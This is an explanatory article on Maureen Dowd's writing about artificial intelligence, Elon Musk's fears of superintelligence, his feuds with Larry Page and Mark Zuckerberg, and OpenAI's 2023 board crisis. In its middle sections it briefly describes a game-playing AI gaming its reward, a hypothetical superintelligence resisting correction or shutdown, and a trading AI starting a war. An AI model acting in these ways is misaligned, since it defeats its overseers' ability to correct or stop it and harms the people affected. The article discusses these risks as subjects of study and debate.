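# Maureen Dowd on Elon Musk and the risks of artificial intelligence

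## Who is Maureen Dowd, and how did she come to write about AI?

Maureen Dowd is an American opinion columnist for *The New York Times*. She writes mostly about politicians, and often about Hollywood and relations between the sexes. Since 2014 she has also written repeatedly about artificial intelligence and the people who build it. Her best-known piece on AI is a profile of the entrepreneur Elon Musk, which *Vanity Fair* published in spring 2017.

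Dowd began in 1974 as an editorial assistant at *The Washington Star*, a daily newspaper, and became a sports columnist and feature writer there. When the *Star* closed in 1981, she went to *Time* magazine, and in 1983 she joined *The New York Times* as a metropolitan reporter. She moved to the paper's Washington bureau in 1986, reported from the White House, and has been an opinion columnist since 1995. According to *Maureen Dowd*, a short speaker's biography from Munk Debates, she has covered four presidential campaigns.

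Dowd won the Pulitzer Prize for commentary in 1999 for ten columns on President Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. The first, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Not suitable for children*, ran on 25 January 1998 and gives a fair idea of how she works. She lists the charges against Clinton (he lies, he cheats, his team smears the women who complain) and answers each with "Knew that". When she reaches a report that he picked out a dress for a woman, she writes "Didn't know that." Through the jokes, she argues that most of what the scandal exposed about Clinton's character was already familiar, and that the people around him had decided to live with it.

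### How she writes about power

In CBS Sunday Morning's *Extended Interview* (2025), Dowd recalled that when she became a White House reporter, only the second woman to hold that job at the *Times*, she thought she might cover the place "like a Shakespearean court". Many of the men thought this silly and told her to stick to policy or the horse race. She defends her approach by arguing that Watergate, Vietnam and Iraq all go back to a president's "gremlins", not to any policy he stated as a candidate. That is a very strong claim to rest on three cases. She later took the same approach to technology executives, and some critics have long complained that she focuses on the person at the expense of the policy.

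Dowd often compares politicians to characters from plays and films. In the same interview she likens Donald Trump to Lear howling at the moon and to Julius Caesar grabbing for a crown, and George W. Bush to Othello, with Vice President Dick Cheney as the Iago who worked on his insecurities. She once compared Hillary Clinton to the Terminator, the killer machine of the film series, years before she wrote about actual robots. She also gives politicians nicknames, such as "W" for Bush, "Big Time" for Cheney and "Spock" for Barack Obama.

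Sometimes the mixture doesn't work. In 2008 Dowd wrote that Bill Clinton was starting to make King Lear look like Ryan Seacrest, the host of *American Idol*. Barrett (2008) reported in *Yes, She Can!* that the staff of the *Columbia Journalism Review* needed an English major's help to reach even a tentative reading of the line.

Her other main tool is the long interview. *Notorious*, her 2025 collection, includes Musk, along with Paul Newman, Uma Thurman and Mel Brooks. In passages quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *A cranky Kevin Costner and a resilient Uma Thurman* (2025), Dowd says she has always been fascinated by "how powerful people wield power". Famous people mostly deliver a "well-rehearsed riff", she says, so she tries to steer them onto "some weird subject that gets them off script". Sometimes, she adds, they simply surprise her, as the actor Daniel Craig did in 2013 when he told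 her his household banned devices in the bedroom.

Dowd has been less careful with research findings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Caricature* (2005) relayed complaints from two academics, Caryl Rivers and Rosalind Barnett, about her book *Are Men Necessary?* Dowd had cited a British finding that a woman's likelihood of marrying fell by almost 60 percent for every 15 points of IQ above the average. Rivers and Barnett pointed out that the data came from people born in 1921. It seems reasonable, then, to treat her AI columns as a good source for what powerful people told her in person but a weaker one for what research shows.

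### "Silicon Valley Sharknado"

Dowd was interested in technology companies well before she was interested in AI. Around 2009 she interviewed Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, and asked him whether the company's technology was "Friend or foe?" He replied, "We claim we're friends." Dowd tells this story in her autumn 2021 column, *AI may turn us all into the family pet*.

By July 2014 Dowd had devoted a whole column to AI. *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014) appeared online on 8 July and in print the next day, and other papers, including the Las Vegas Sun, also ran it. The title comes from a series of television films about storms full of sharks. Dowd opens with the trailer for the sequel, finds it promising, and says this leaves her free to worry about "rampaging robots".

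Dowd wrote about AI after Musk gave an interview to the business channel CNBC three weeks earlier. Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. Weiss reported in *Elon Musk* (2014) that he told CNBC he was not after a return and liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on". He talked about "scary outcomes" like those in *The Terminator*, whose human characters had not expected their machines to turn on them, and added a Monty Python joke about nobody expecting the Spanish Inquisition. Dowd recounts all this with relish and wonders in brackets why Musk has not invented his own fragrance.

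Then she turns to the optimists. Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, expected AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and overtake it by 2045, a moment he calls "the singularity". He conceded that IBM's Watson system had read 200 million Wikipedia pages and still didn't understand that if John sells Mary his red Volvo, the car changes owners. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted that algorithms and machines would replace 80 percent of doctors.

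Dowd quotes a rare joint interview that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had just given. Brin said that people should presume machines will someday reason and think better than humans do. Page, who then ran the company, granted that people could lose their jobs, but said that 90 percent of people used to be farmers and looked forward to a "time of abundance" with more hours for family and hobbies. Dowd replies that we would spend those hours staring at our iPads. In January of that year, Google had bought DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded and still leads. Dowd introduces him as a game designer, neuroscientist and former child chess prodigy.

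Dowd gives most of the last third to a sceptic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He told her that nobody has worked out how to make a machine that thinks for itself, and that the companies instead have "a giant mash-up of real brains". A translation program, for example, takes matching phrases from the work of human translators, who get nothing for it, and a company with enough data on doctors could assemble a simulated doctor in the same way. He argues that talk of thinking machines hides the people whose work goes into them: "We are throwing people out of work based on a fantasy." Dowd sides with him in her closing lines, where she calls the companies siphoning off human intelligence the real sharks.

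Musk and Lanier can't both be right, because Musk's worry requires a machine that can act against its makers, and Lanier says nobody knows how to build one. Dowd doesn't try to settle the disagreement, I suspect because both men give her a reason to distrust Google's owners. The Terminator is there mostly for comedy, and the column's detailed fears are about jobs and who profits from other people's data, so it would be a stretch to call it a warning about human extinction. Lanier told Dowd that "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one", but engineers have since built machines that reason without a complete theory of the brain, largely by training them on vast amounts of human writing. His point about the unpaid people in the mash-up has held up much better.

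### What Musk was afraid of

Musk became more specific a few weeks after Dowd's column. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) quotes two Twitter posts from 3 August 2014 in which he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also hoped that humans were not merely "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

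Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, unlike a program that only drives a car or plays chess. An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, for example by leaving people alive but never again able to decide anything important for themselves. The term doesn't cover a terrible war from which humanity recovers.

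The problem of alignment, making AI systems pursue what people intend and value, links the two ideas. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes a system that researchers trained to play a boat-racing video game by encouraging it to win as many points as it could. It won points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. The researchers wanted good racing, but they had rewarded the score. The worry about superintelligence is that a system much cleverer than its makers might pursue a slightly wrong goal just as literally, and might resist correction because it could not reach its goal if someone switched it off. The Terminator comparison is misleading because this argument does not require the machine to hate anyone.

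Many researchers were unpersuaded. At a conference in March 2018, which Metz also describes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks told the writer Sam Harris that the danger was "something you have made up" and implied that nobody could prove it right or wrong. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that existing systems were too limited to justify the worry, and that AI scientists saw it as "very much a fringe argument". Etzioni's point has lost most of its force because it depended on how weak the systems of 2018 were. Brooks's objection has weakened too, because researchers can now test working systems for behaviour that Harris could only imagine.

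Musk said his most famous line, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium on 24 October 2014. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering a question from the audience. The fullest quotation is in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Musk had joined CSER's advisory board some months before the symposium. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. He was thinking of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon he has summoned, but is wrong. This illustrates the alignment problem better than the Terminator does, because the man's mistake is his confidence.

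Musk also said he was leaning more and more towards having regulators supervise AI, "maybe at the national and international level". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described this less tentatively, as a call for an international regulatory framework.

Musk acted on his worry about AI in January 2015 by giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with existential risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) connects the gift with an open letter in which leading AI researchers asked for work on systems "doing what we want them to do", a goal known as alignment. He was also building AI himself. Metz reports that a few weeks after arguing over dinner that the technology was dangerous, Musk called another guest to ask for the names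 of top researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. In January 2017, at a gathering of AI researchers in California, he said that the world was headed for "either superintelligence or civilization ending", and proposed connecting human brains directly to machines. Neuralink, his company for doing so, followed within months.

### The other people in the story

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), hosted that dinner in November 2014. He thought Musk was an alarmist and had brought two of his AI researchers to change Musk's mind, but they failed. Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme. He said the threat had not arrived, but that people should prepare for it before it did.

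Sam Altman founded OpenAI with Musk and others in 2015. According to Metz, its aim was to create superintelligence with safeguards to keep it under control, so it began as a response to Musk's fears. Musk later left, Altman became chief executive, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Dario Amodei was a senior researcher at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI.

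Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught theorist who works outside the AI companies. In 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and he worked on alignment long before the large laboratories did. He believes that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and he wants governments to stop the companies from building one.

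### Dowd takes up the demon

Dowd wrote about AI at least once between the Sharknado column and the *Vanity Fair* profile, in April 2015, after the release of *Ex Machina*, a film about a nearly human robot named Ava. The distributor used a line of hers in a trailer, "Are women necessary? Not with Ava around", which plays on the title of her 2005 book. *Are women necessary?* uses the line as its headline.

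By 2021 Dowd's tone had changed. In the column that recalls her first meeting with Schmidt, she writes that she agrees with Musk that building AI without a kill switch, a reliable way to shut it down, is "summoning the demon". The kill switch is her addition, as Musk's remarks at MIT did not mention one. She also borrows Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's idea that humans could end up as the family pets, and adds "(If we're lucky.)"

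Schmidt, whom she was interviewing again, did not expect a robot overlord. He thought AI systems would be very smart in ways unlike humans, and said, "We're going to have to coexist." He had more immediate worries, about a child whose best friend is a machine and a ship's captain with 24 seconds to decide whether to trust a computer's warning of a missile. Lanier, who also reappears, scorns the "science-fiction fantasy" of AI and the men who think themselves "supergods". Although Dowd agrees with Musk, she suggests in the same column that asking whether humans will lose control to AI may already be out of date, because technology is manipulating them now. She blames the "lords of the cloud", her name for the heads of the large technology companies. Schmidt himself admitted that their lack of foresight had been "foolish".

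## What did the 2017 Vanity Fair feature report, and how has it held up?

*Vanity Fair* published Dowd's profile of Musk, "Elon Musk's Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse", online in March 2017 and dated it April. The account of its contents below is second-hand, drawn from journalists' summaries and from Dowd's later columns about the people she interviewed. In those columns she sometimes quotes a remark without saying whether it had appeared in the profile.

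### What Dowd reported

The fullest summary of the feature is Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017). Dowd reported that Musk wanted to settle Mars partly so that people would have a "bolt-hole" if "AI goes rogue and turns on humanity". She wrote that he held a stake in DeepMind to keep a "wary eye" on the company, the same reason he had given CNBC in 2014. He thought Larry Page might create "something evil by accident". He also expected people to communicate with their computers within a handful of years through a "neural lace", a mesh implanted in the brain. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk still described "AI-human symbiosis" as Neuralink's goal nine years later.

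Dowd also included Musk's doubters, some of whom called him a "drama queen" and said the warnings were good for his brand. But Ashlee Vance, Musk's biographer, told her he was sincere and "brutally logical". Two more of her interviews appear in Clancy (2017), *Why Elon Musk Worries About Artificial Intelligence*. Ray Kurzweil said that the promise and peril of AI were "deeply intertwined". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had just left the Chinese company Baidu, found it "fascinating" how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation", and thought Musk had correctly seen how much value AI would create. Ng seems to have been politely suggesting that Musk's interest was commercial.

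Dowd's January 2023 column, *A.I.: Actually Insipid Until It's Actively Insidious*, includes a remark Musk made to her about AI. It's great when the emperor is Marcus Aurelius, he said, but "not so great when the emperor is Caligula". His point seems to be that AI could give one ruler so much power that everybody else would depend on whether that ruler was a philosopher like Marcus Aurelius or was as cruel as Caligula. This danger is different from a machine escaping control. A perfectly obedient machine would make it worse, and a kill switch wouldn't help much if a cruel ruler controlled it.

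Musk's conduct soon afterwards fits badly with this fear. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* report, cites four people familiar with the matter who said that in late 2017 he planned to take control of OpenAI from Altman and the other founders, turn it into a commercial operation and join it to Tesla. When the others resisted, Musk quit, and he told the staff in February 2018.

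In *OpenAI, Elon Musk (who's the good guy), and the coming apocalypse* (2023), Dowd recalls interviewing Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in 2016 at OpenAI's makeshift San Francisco headquarters. She writes that they presented themselves as "our Praetorian guard" against runaway AI and the people who might misuse it. Sutskever told her, "We are explicitly not trying to enrich ourselves." Brockman said it wasn't enough to build the technology and "toss it over the fence". Whatever they meant at the time, Sutskever's assurance has aged badly, since Roytburg reports that OpenAI was worth roughly $730 billion by April 2026.

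Dowd also met Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. In *If you're not worried about AI, time to take another look* (2025), she says he was then studying how to make an AI system want to keep its off switch once it began to modify itself. A system that can rewrite its own code can also remove a switch that gets in the way of its goal. Dowd's columns usually make the kill switch sound like something companies could install if they cared enough. Yudkowsky's problem was harder, because companies that cared would still need to know how to build a switch that a clever enough system would leave alone. By 2025, she writes, he believed that "more drastic measures" were needed.

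### Hassabis and the SpaceX canteen

Musk seems to have got his fear of AI from Demis Hassabis, whose company, DeepMind, he later feared. Walter Isaacson describes their early conversations in his 2023 biography of Musk, in a passage that appears in Readly's *The control key*. Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to his rocket factory. There, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines could surpass humans and perhaps decide to dispose of them. After almost a minute of silence, Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and he invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

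Metz and colleagues also describe this lunch, but in their version Hassabis says the Mars plan would work only as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them. In Isaacson's version AI is another reason to go to Mars, while here it is a reason going might not help. This is a problem for the "bolt-hole" that Dowd reported, because distance would protect people on Mars from an asteroid hitting Earth, but a superintelligence could presumably build a rocket and follow them.

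Keeping a "wary eye" gave Musk little control. He tried to raise money to stop Google from buying DeepMind, and told Hassabis that "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes the line from Isaacson's book. Hassabis sold anyway. Metz and colleagues put the price at $650 million and say the founders insisted on two conditions: no military use of DeepMind's technology, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee its most advanced work. Mark Zuckerberg had offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Musk made a profit on his stake but was unhappy.

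In 2018 Hassabis told Metz that things would get serious "in the decades to come", but he now describes a shorter timeline. In April 2026 he said that winning the commercial race mattered much less than getting artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the human brain can do, "safely over the line for humanity". *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he admitted this would be "very hard" given current world politics. In August he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes a statement in which he called AGI "close at hand".

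In Dublin in October, Hassabis described the year's hacks by AI agents as "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he expected bigger incidents within a year or two if security didn't catch up, though he thought existing systems were too weak to do major damage. On 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI and called regulation and governance "very important", according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026). Hassabis has held roughly the same view of the danger since 2012, while building the technology he warns about, but his estimate of how much time is left has changed.

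### Musk and Page

Musk and Larry Page had been close friends for more than a decade, and Musk often slept at Page's house. The usual story is that they fell out over AI at one of Musk's birthday parties in Napa Valley, where Page called him a speciesist, meaning someone who favours humans over digital minds. Accounts differ on when this happened and whether it ended the friendship.

Isaacson places the argument in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter, since it would just be the next stage of evolution and a machine's mind could be as valuable as a human's. "Well, yes, I am pro-human," Musk replied. Neither man argued his position very well. Even if a conscious machine matters as much as a person, it doesn't follow that machines would be justified in getting rid of the people who already exist. Musk said he favored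 humans but didn't explain why they should come first.

Metz and colleagues report that the quarrel took place in July 2015, beside a fire pit on the first night of a three-day party. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that in that case "we're doomed".

The later date is probably right. The reporters spoke to two of the guests, and Musk dated the exchange to 2015 when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Page was also still friendly with Musk in 2014, when he said he would rather leave his money to Musk than to charity, as Jane Thier recalled in a 2023 article for Fortune. A quarrel in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind, would help explain why Musk tried to block the purchase, while one in 2015 would have come a few weeks before the dinner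 with Altman that led to OpenAI. They may have had the same argument twice, since Isaacson says Musk raised the subject "almost obsessively".

Dowd has given both explanations of the break. Dowd (2023) wrote in May that, by Musk's account, the friendship fractured when he pressed his case about AI and Page accused him of being a speciesist. In her December column, she wrote that Page was furious because Musk had lured Sutskever away from Google, and that Page "broke with him". Isaacson's biography, which she cites in the second column, came out between the two, so it may well have changed her mind. She doesn't tell her readers that the story has changed, and she drops the words "Musk said" and states his version as fact.

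Musk's own accounts differ on who ended the friendship. He called the insult "the last straw", which suggests that he did. But he told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" over Sutskever's hiring and "refused to hang out with me anymore". He also testified that after the hiring Page "refused to speak to me ever again", according to a Reuters story published by Aaj News as *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. The hiring is the less flattering explanation for Musk, which makes it more credible, although in court it also helped him show how much he had done for OpenAI. It is hard to reconcile with the account by Metz and colleagues, who say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, months before OpenAI existed.

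Page doesn't appear to have answered Musk's account in public, and Musk's version of what Page said has become harsher. In court, Musk testified that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine "so long as artificial intelligence survives". That goes well beyond the merging and competing that Metz and colleagues describe. By then Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages in a case that centered on OpenAI's founding purpose, and he told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. OpenAI's lead lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes".

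Evidence submitted before the trial supports Musk's account of why he founded OpenAI, but not his account of what Page said. It showed that Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2014 Page praised Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" and called it "a worthy goal", which seems at odds with being willing to lose humanity. But this was a friendly remark about a friend's company, so it is weak evidence. The safest reading is that Page thought digital minds could matter as much as human ones. Only Musk's word supports the claim that Page would accept human extinction.

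### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk's dispute with Mark Zuckerberg is easier to check, because they had much of it in public. Newser reports that Dowd's profile described Zuckerberg "throwing shade" at Musk. A few months later, in July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". He gave them an example similar to one he had used in a Werner Herzog documentary. In it, an investment fund tells its AI only to maximise the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer companies, buys defence stocks and starts a war.

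Asked about such warnings during a live video from his backyard, Zuckerberg said he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called their attitude "pretty irresponsible". On 25 July Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". That evening Zuckerberg posted about the good that AI could do in health care and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the award as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding wasn't so limited.

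Zuckerberg's case for optimism is an argument against delay. If AI can prevent road deaths and improve medical care, frightening people into slowing it down harms patients and passengers. Musk accepts this argument when it suits him. In his 2018 reconstruction of the feud, Metz describes a Tesla earnings call on which Musk scolded the news media for not focusing on the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent.

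But the argument doesn't address Musk's warning. A technology can save many lives and still carry a small chance of killing everyone, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to think that chance was negligible. It's also hard to be sure that a system is safe if you can't explain its decisions, and in April 2018 Zuckerberg told Congress that many of his company's AI systems made decisions "in ways that people don't really understand".

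Metz's account of Musk and Zuckerberg's dinner in November 2014 is also incomplete, because neither man would discuss it in detail. Yann LeCun, a guest who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and took Zuckerberg's side, remembers Musk telling the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." LeCun had no reason to make Musk look sincere, so his recollection is better evidence of Musk's sincerity than most of what Musk has said about himself.

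### How readers received the profile

Clancy, writing in *Fortune* on 27 March 2017, recommended the profile and said Dowd had done "a masterful job" of showing where noted AI enthusiasts stood on the ethics. getAbstract, a service that summarises books and articles, rated it 7 and noted that not everyone in the profile agreed with Musk.

Dowd reprinted the profile in *Notorious* in 2025. Niall O'Dowd, the founder of IrishCentral, called it the best essay explaining AI that he had seen, "a deeply researched piece that should scare the bejaysus out of everyone". He admires nearly everything Dowd writes, and he doesn't say which parts of the explanation he found so good. He notes that she wrote it before Musk's turn to the radical right, so the Musk in the profile is rather different from the one the book's readers knew from the news.

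Clancy also objected that "Methinks Musk doth protest too much," because Tesla's self-driving cars and SpaceX's rockets both depended on machine learning. In 2017 this was a fairly weak point. Musk was afraid of superintelligence, and he could consistently build software that steers a car while warning against machines smarter than the people who made them.

The objection became much stronger in July 2023, when Musk launched xAI, which competes directly with OpenAI and Google. At the trial in 2026 he argued that nobody who hoped to profit from AI should control it, or it would end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, as Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). By then SpaceX, the company that was supposed to build the refuge on Mars, had bought xAI. Clancy had wondered whether Musk was truly frightened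 or putting on a show, and decided that it might not matter, because he was making people think about the subject either way. That view was reasonable when Musk was mostly a critic, but it is harder to accept now that he asks the public to trust him with the technology.

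## What have her columns argued since ChatGPT?

Dowd's first column about ChatGPT, in January 2023, is mostly comic. OpenAI had released the chatbot a few weeks earlier, and she spent an afternoon asking it to impersonate writers. As Shakespeare, it said it was "a mere machine", but it wrote her a sonnet with lips "as sweet as summer's ripest fruit" and a five-act comedy in which a nobleman catches her among his jewels and marries her. When she asked for Sylvia Plath, it replied that this would be "inappropriate". Dowd decided that ChatGPT was "typing, not writing", echoing Truman Capote's insult to Jack Kerouac, and that the creative spark "requires humanity".

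That is fair enough as a review of the ChatGPT of 2023, but a dull sonnet from one program can't settle what later programs will write. Dowd half admits this with the words "for now", but then jumps to the idea that AI could "soon" be sentient and that people will need "our dog bowls". A machine wouldn't need sentience, the capacity to feel, to be dangerous. Elsewhere in the column she worries about disinformation campaigns "at lightning speed" and quotes Lanier's prediction that it will become cheaper to show fakes than reality. This is a better worry, and a program that only produces text could make it come true.

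She also writes that the companies "won't pull the plug when their baby turns into M3gan", the killer doll of a film then in cinemas. In May she made a different complaint, that they "have no interest in installing a kill switch". Dowd doesn't seem to notice that the two problems need different remedies. Giving someone outside the company the power to order a shutdown would help if a switch exists and nobody will press it, but if nobody has built one that works, the remedy is research.

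### The case for English majors

By May 2023 Dowd had finished a master's degree in English literature at Columbia University, and the subject seemed to be disappearing. In a column that month, which The Irish Times reprinted, she reports that Harvard's English department had dropped its poetry requirement and that the trustees of Marymount University in Virginia had voted to phase out majors including English, history and philosophy. She thinks the timing is terrible because Americans are starting to wrestle with dangerous questions about AI and "could use an army of thoughtful English majors to help sort it out".

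The argument comes from Leon Wieseltier, the editor of the journal *Liberties*. He told Dowd that people must be able to "think in nontechnological terms" to tell good from evil in new inventions, and asked whether they were going to trust "the engineers and the capitalists" to do it for them. He is right that knowing how a system works doesn't settle whether anyone ought to build it. But that doesn't mean English majors would decide well, and Dowd gives no example of a reader of Milton who made a better decision about a machine than an engineer did. Someone also has to judge whether the kill switch will work, and knowing *Frankenstein* doesn't help much with that.

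### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and by 22 November he had his job back. The board was part of a non-profit that controlled the company selling ChatGPT, and its directors had a duty to serve OpenAI's charitable mission rather than investors. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them but gave no details. Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, who had voted against Altman and told him of the decision, also signed the letter and said he regretted his part. Three of the four directors who had voted Altman out then left the board.

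Dowd responded on 2 December with a column about OpenAI's lost purpose. She compared the company to an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which aliens arrive with a book called *To Serve Man*, and people find out too late that it is a cookbook. She argued that the founders had promised to guard humanity, but Altman was now running "a for-profit outfit" and was "less interested in peril than investors". The failed coup terrified her because it showed that everyone was "totally at the mercy of Silicon Valley boys with their toys". Picciano (2023) reprinted the column under its original headline in a blog post, *Maureen Dowd on "Sam Altman, Sugarcoating the Apocalypse"*, and concluded that governments don't have the means to control AI.

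The firing doesn't clearly support either conclusion. OpenAI's founders had set up the non-profit board to restrain commercial pressure, and the directors did try to use that power. They failed because the staff and Microsoft could move the company's employees elsewhere before the directors could explain their decision. Calmer people in charge would have faced the same problem, and it is almost no evidence of what a government with legal powers could do.

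Dowd asked whether the board had seen "some progress in the AI algorithm that jolted them" into firing Altman, for fear that he was releasing products without enough regard for safeguards. The question was reasonable at the time. Ten days earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, a system that could solve school math problems, and Dowd mentioned that AI was getting better at "complicated math puzzles".

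The evidence since then mostly suggests that the board did not remove Altman over safety. The board's statement was about his candour. Emmett Shear, interim chief executive for a few days during the crisis, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale came to a similar view in March 2024 and blamed a breakdown in trust, though OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary.

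Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced better evidence. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. The Lowdown Blog (2026) reported that a witness at the 2026 trial confirmed telling the board that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and pitted his executives against one another. Sutskever's grievance was already a year old by the autumn of 2023, so a sudden technical advance that autumn can't explain it.

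Safety did play a part in the board's decision, though a more mundane one than Dowd imagined. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against Altman, said in 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors seem to have decided that they couldn't oversee Altman because they couldn't believe him, regardless of what the company's AI could do. Dowd also guessed that Altman had diminished Sutskever's role at the company, which fits the testimony about undermined executives better than her first guess does.

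Of the people in the column, Dowd is kindest to Musk. She acknowledges his "manic edge" and his offensive tweets, but says he "has been passionate in working against rogue AI" and has lost sleep and friends over it. She doesn't mention xAI, which he had launched less than five months before. She repeats his complaint that he gave OpenAI $100 million, while Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that the early donations at issue in his lawsuit totaled $38 million.

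Her ending is even weaker. She writes that nobody should want a man with a sunny disposition in charge of AI when Musk has just warned that "The apocalypse could come along at any moment." Musk said this at the launch of Tesla's Cybertruck, joking about the end of civilisation to sell a truck, so it is an odd line to contrast with Altman's salesmanship.

### Trump's new courtiers

By January 2025 the people Dowd had interviewed for the *Vanity Fair* profile were competing for Donald Trump's attention. In *Fast Times at West Wing High* she recalls that in 2017 they seemed to give Washington little thought. Zuckerberg had since praised Trump and ended fact-checking at Meta, and Altman had written on X that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways". At the inauguration the technology executives were seated as prominently as former presidents. Dowd thinks they hoped to "reprogram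 the government's regulatory engine" in return for sums that were puny to them.

Much of the column is about a fight over Stargate, a joint venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend about $100 billion, and eventually $500 billion, on computing for AI. Trump announced it with Altman at the White House. Musk, who by then had an office in the West Wing, said the partners didn't have the money. Altman said Musk was wrong, and Musk started posting Altman's old tweets criticising Trump. Trump said Musk was reacting this way because he hated "one of the people" involved.

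Dowd has plenty of evidence of flattery here but little about what it achieved. Later in 2025 Congress removed from Trump's "big, beautiful bill" a provision that would have stopped the states from regulating AI for ten years, which much of the industry had favored. That autumn Dowd herself mentions this early defeat for the companies. Access to the president is clearly valuable, but it didn't get the companies everything they wanted, and the row over Stargate suggests that the executives don't always want the same things.

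By 8 February 2025, two weeks after the Stargate column, Dowd had given up on Musk. Her column that day, which Picciano (2025) called important commentary in *Maureen Dowd on Trump and Musk*, describes Musk and Trump as "Emperors of Chaos". It is about Musk's cuts to the federal government, and AI comes up mainly in a joke. Lanier tells her that Trump would be "an unusually easy person to plausibly fake", and imagines a Trump bot running for a third term on the grounds that it isn't really Trump. Musk had once warned Dowd about what AI would do in the hands of a Caligula. She was now calling him an emperor too, almost entirely because of his conduct in government rather than his record on AI.

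### Companions and dragons

Dowd's autumn 2025 column, first headlined "We're All Going to Die — Soonish!" (Picciano, 2025), opens with Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI. Dowd tried its "companions". Ani, an anime girl in a corset, says that she is 22 but that people think she is 16, and she wears less the longer a user spends with her. Valentine, her male counterpart, took his shirt off on request. Dowd argues that such characters will draw people, especially lonely young men, away from real relationships, and that this conflicts with Musk's boast of being on the human side. Her fear is plausible, but she offers no data on how companions affect their users.

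She then turns to Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dowd connects companions to superintelligence through Soares's argument that a companion has to please people but a superintelligence wouldn't, because "inhuman methods can be very, very capable". Yudkowsky compares present systems to "small, cute hatchling dragons" that will grow up to breathe fire and, more importantly, become smarter than people. He told her that "planning to win a war against something smarter than you is stupid."

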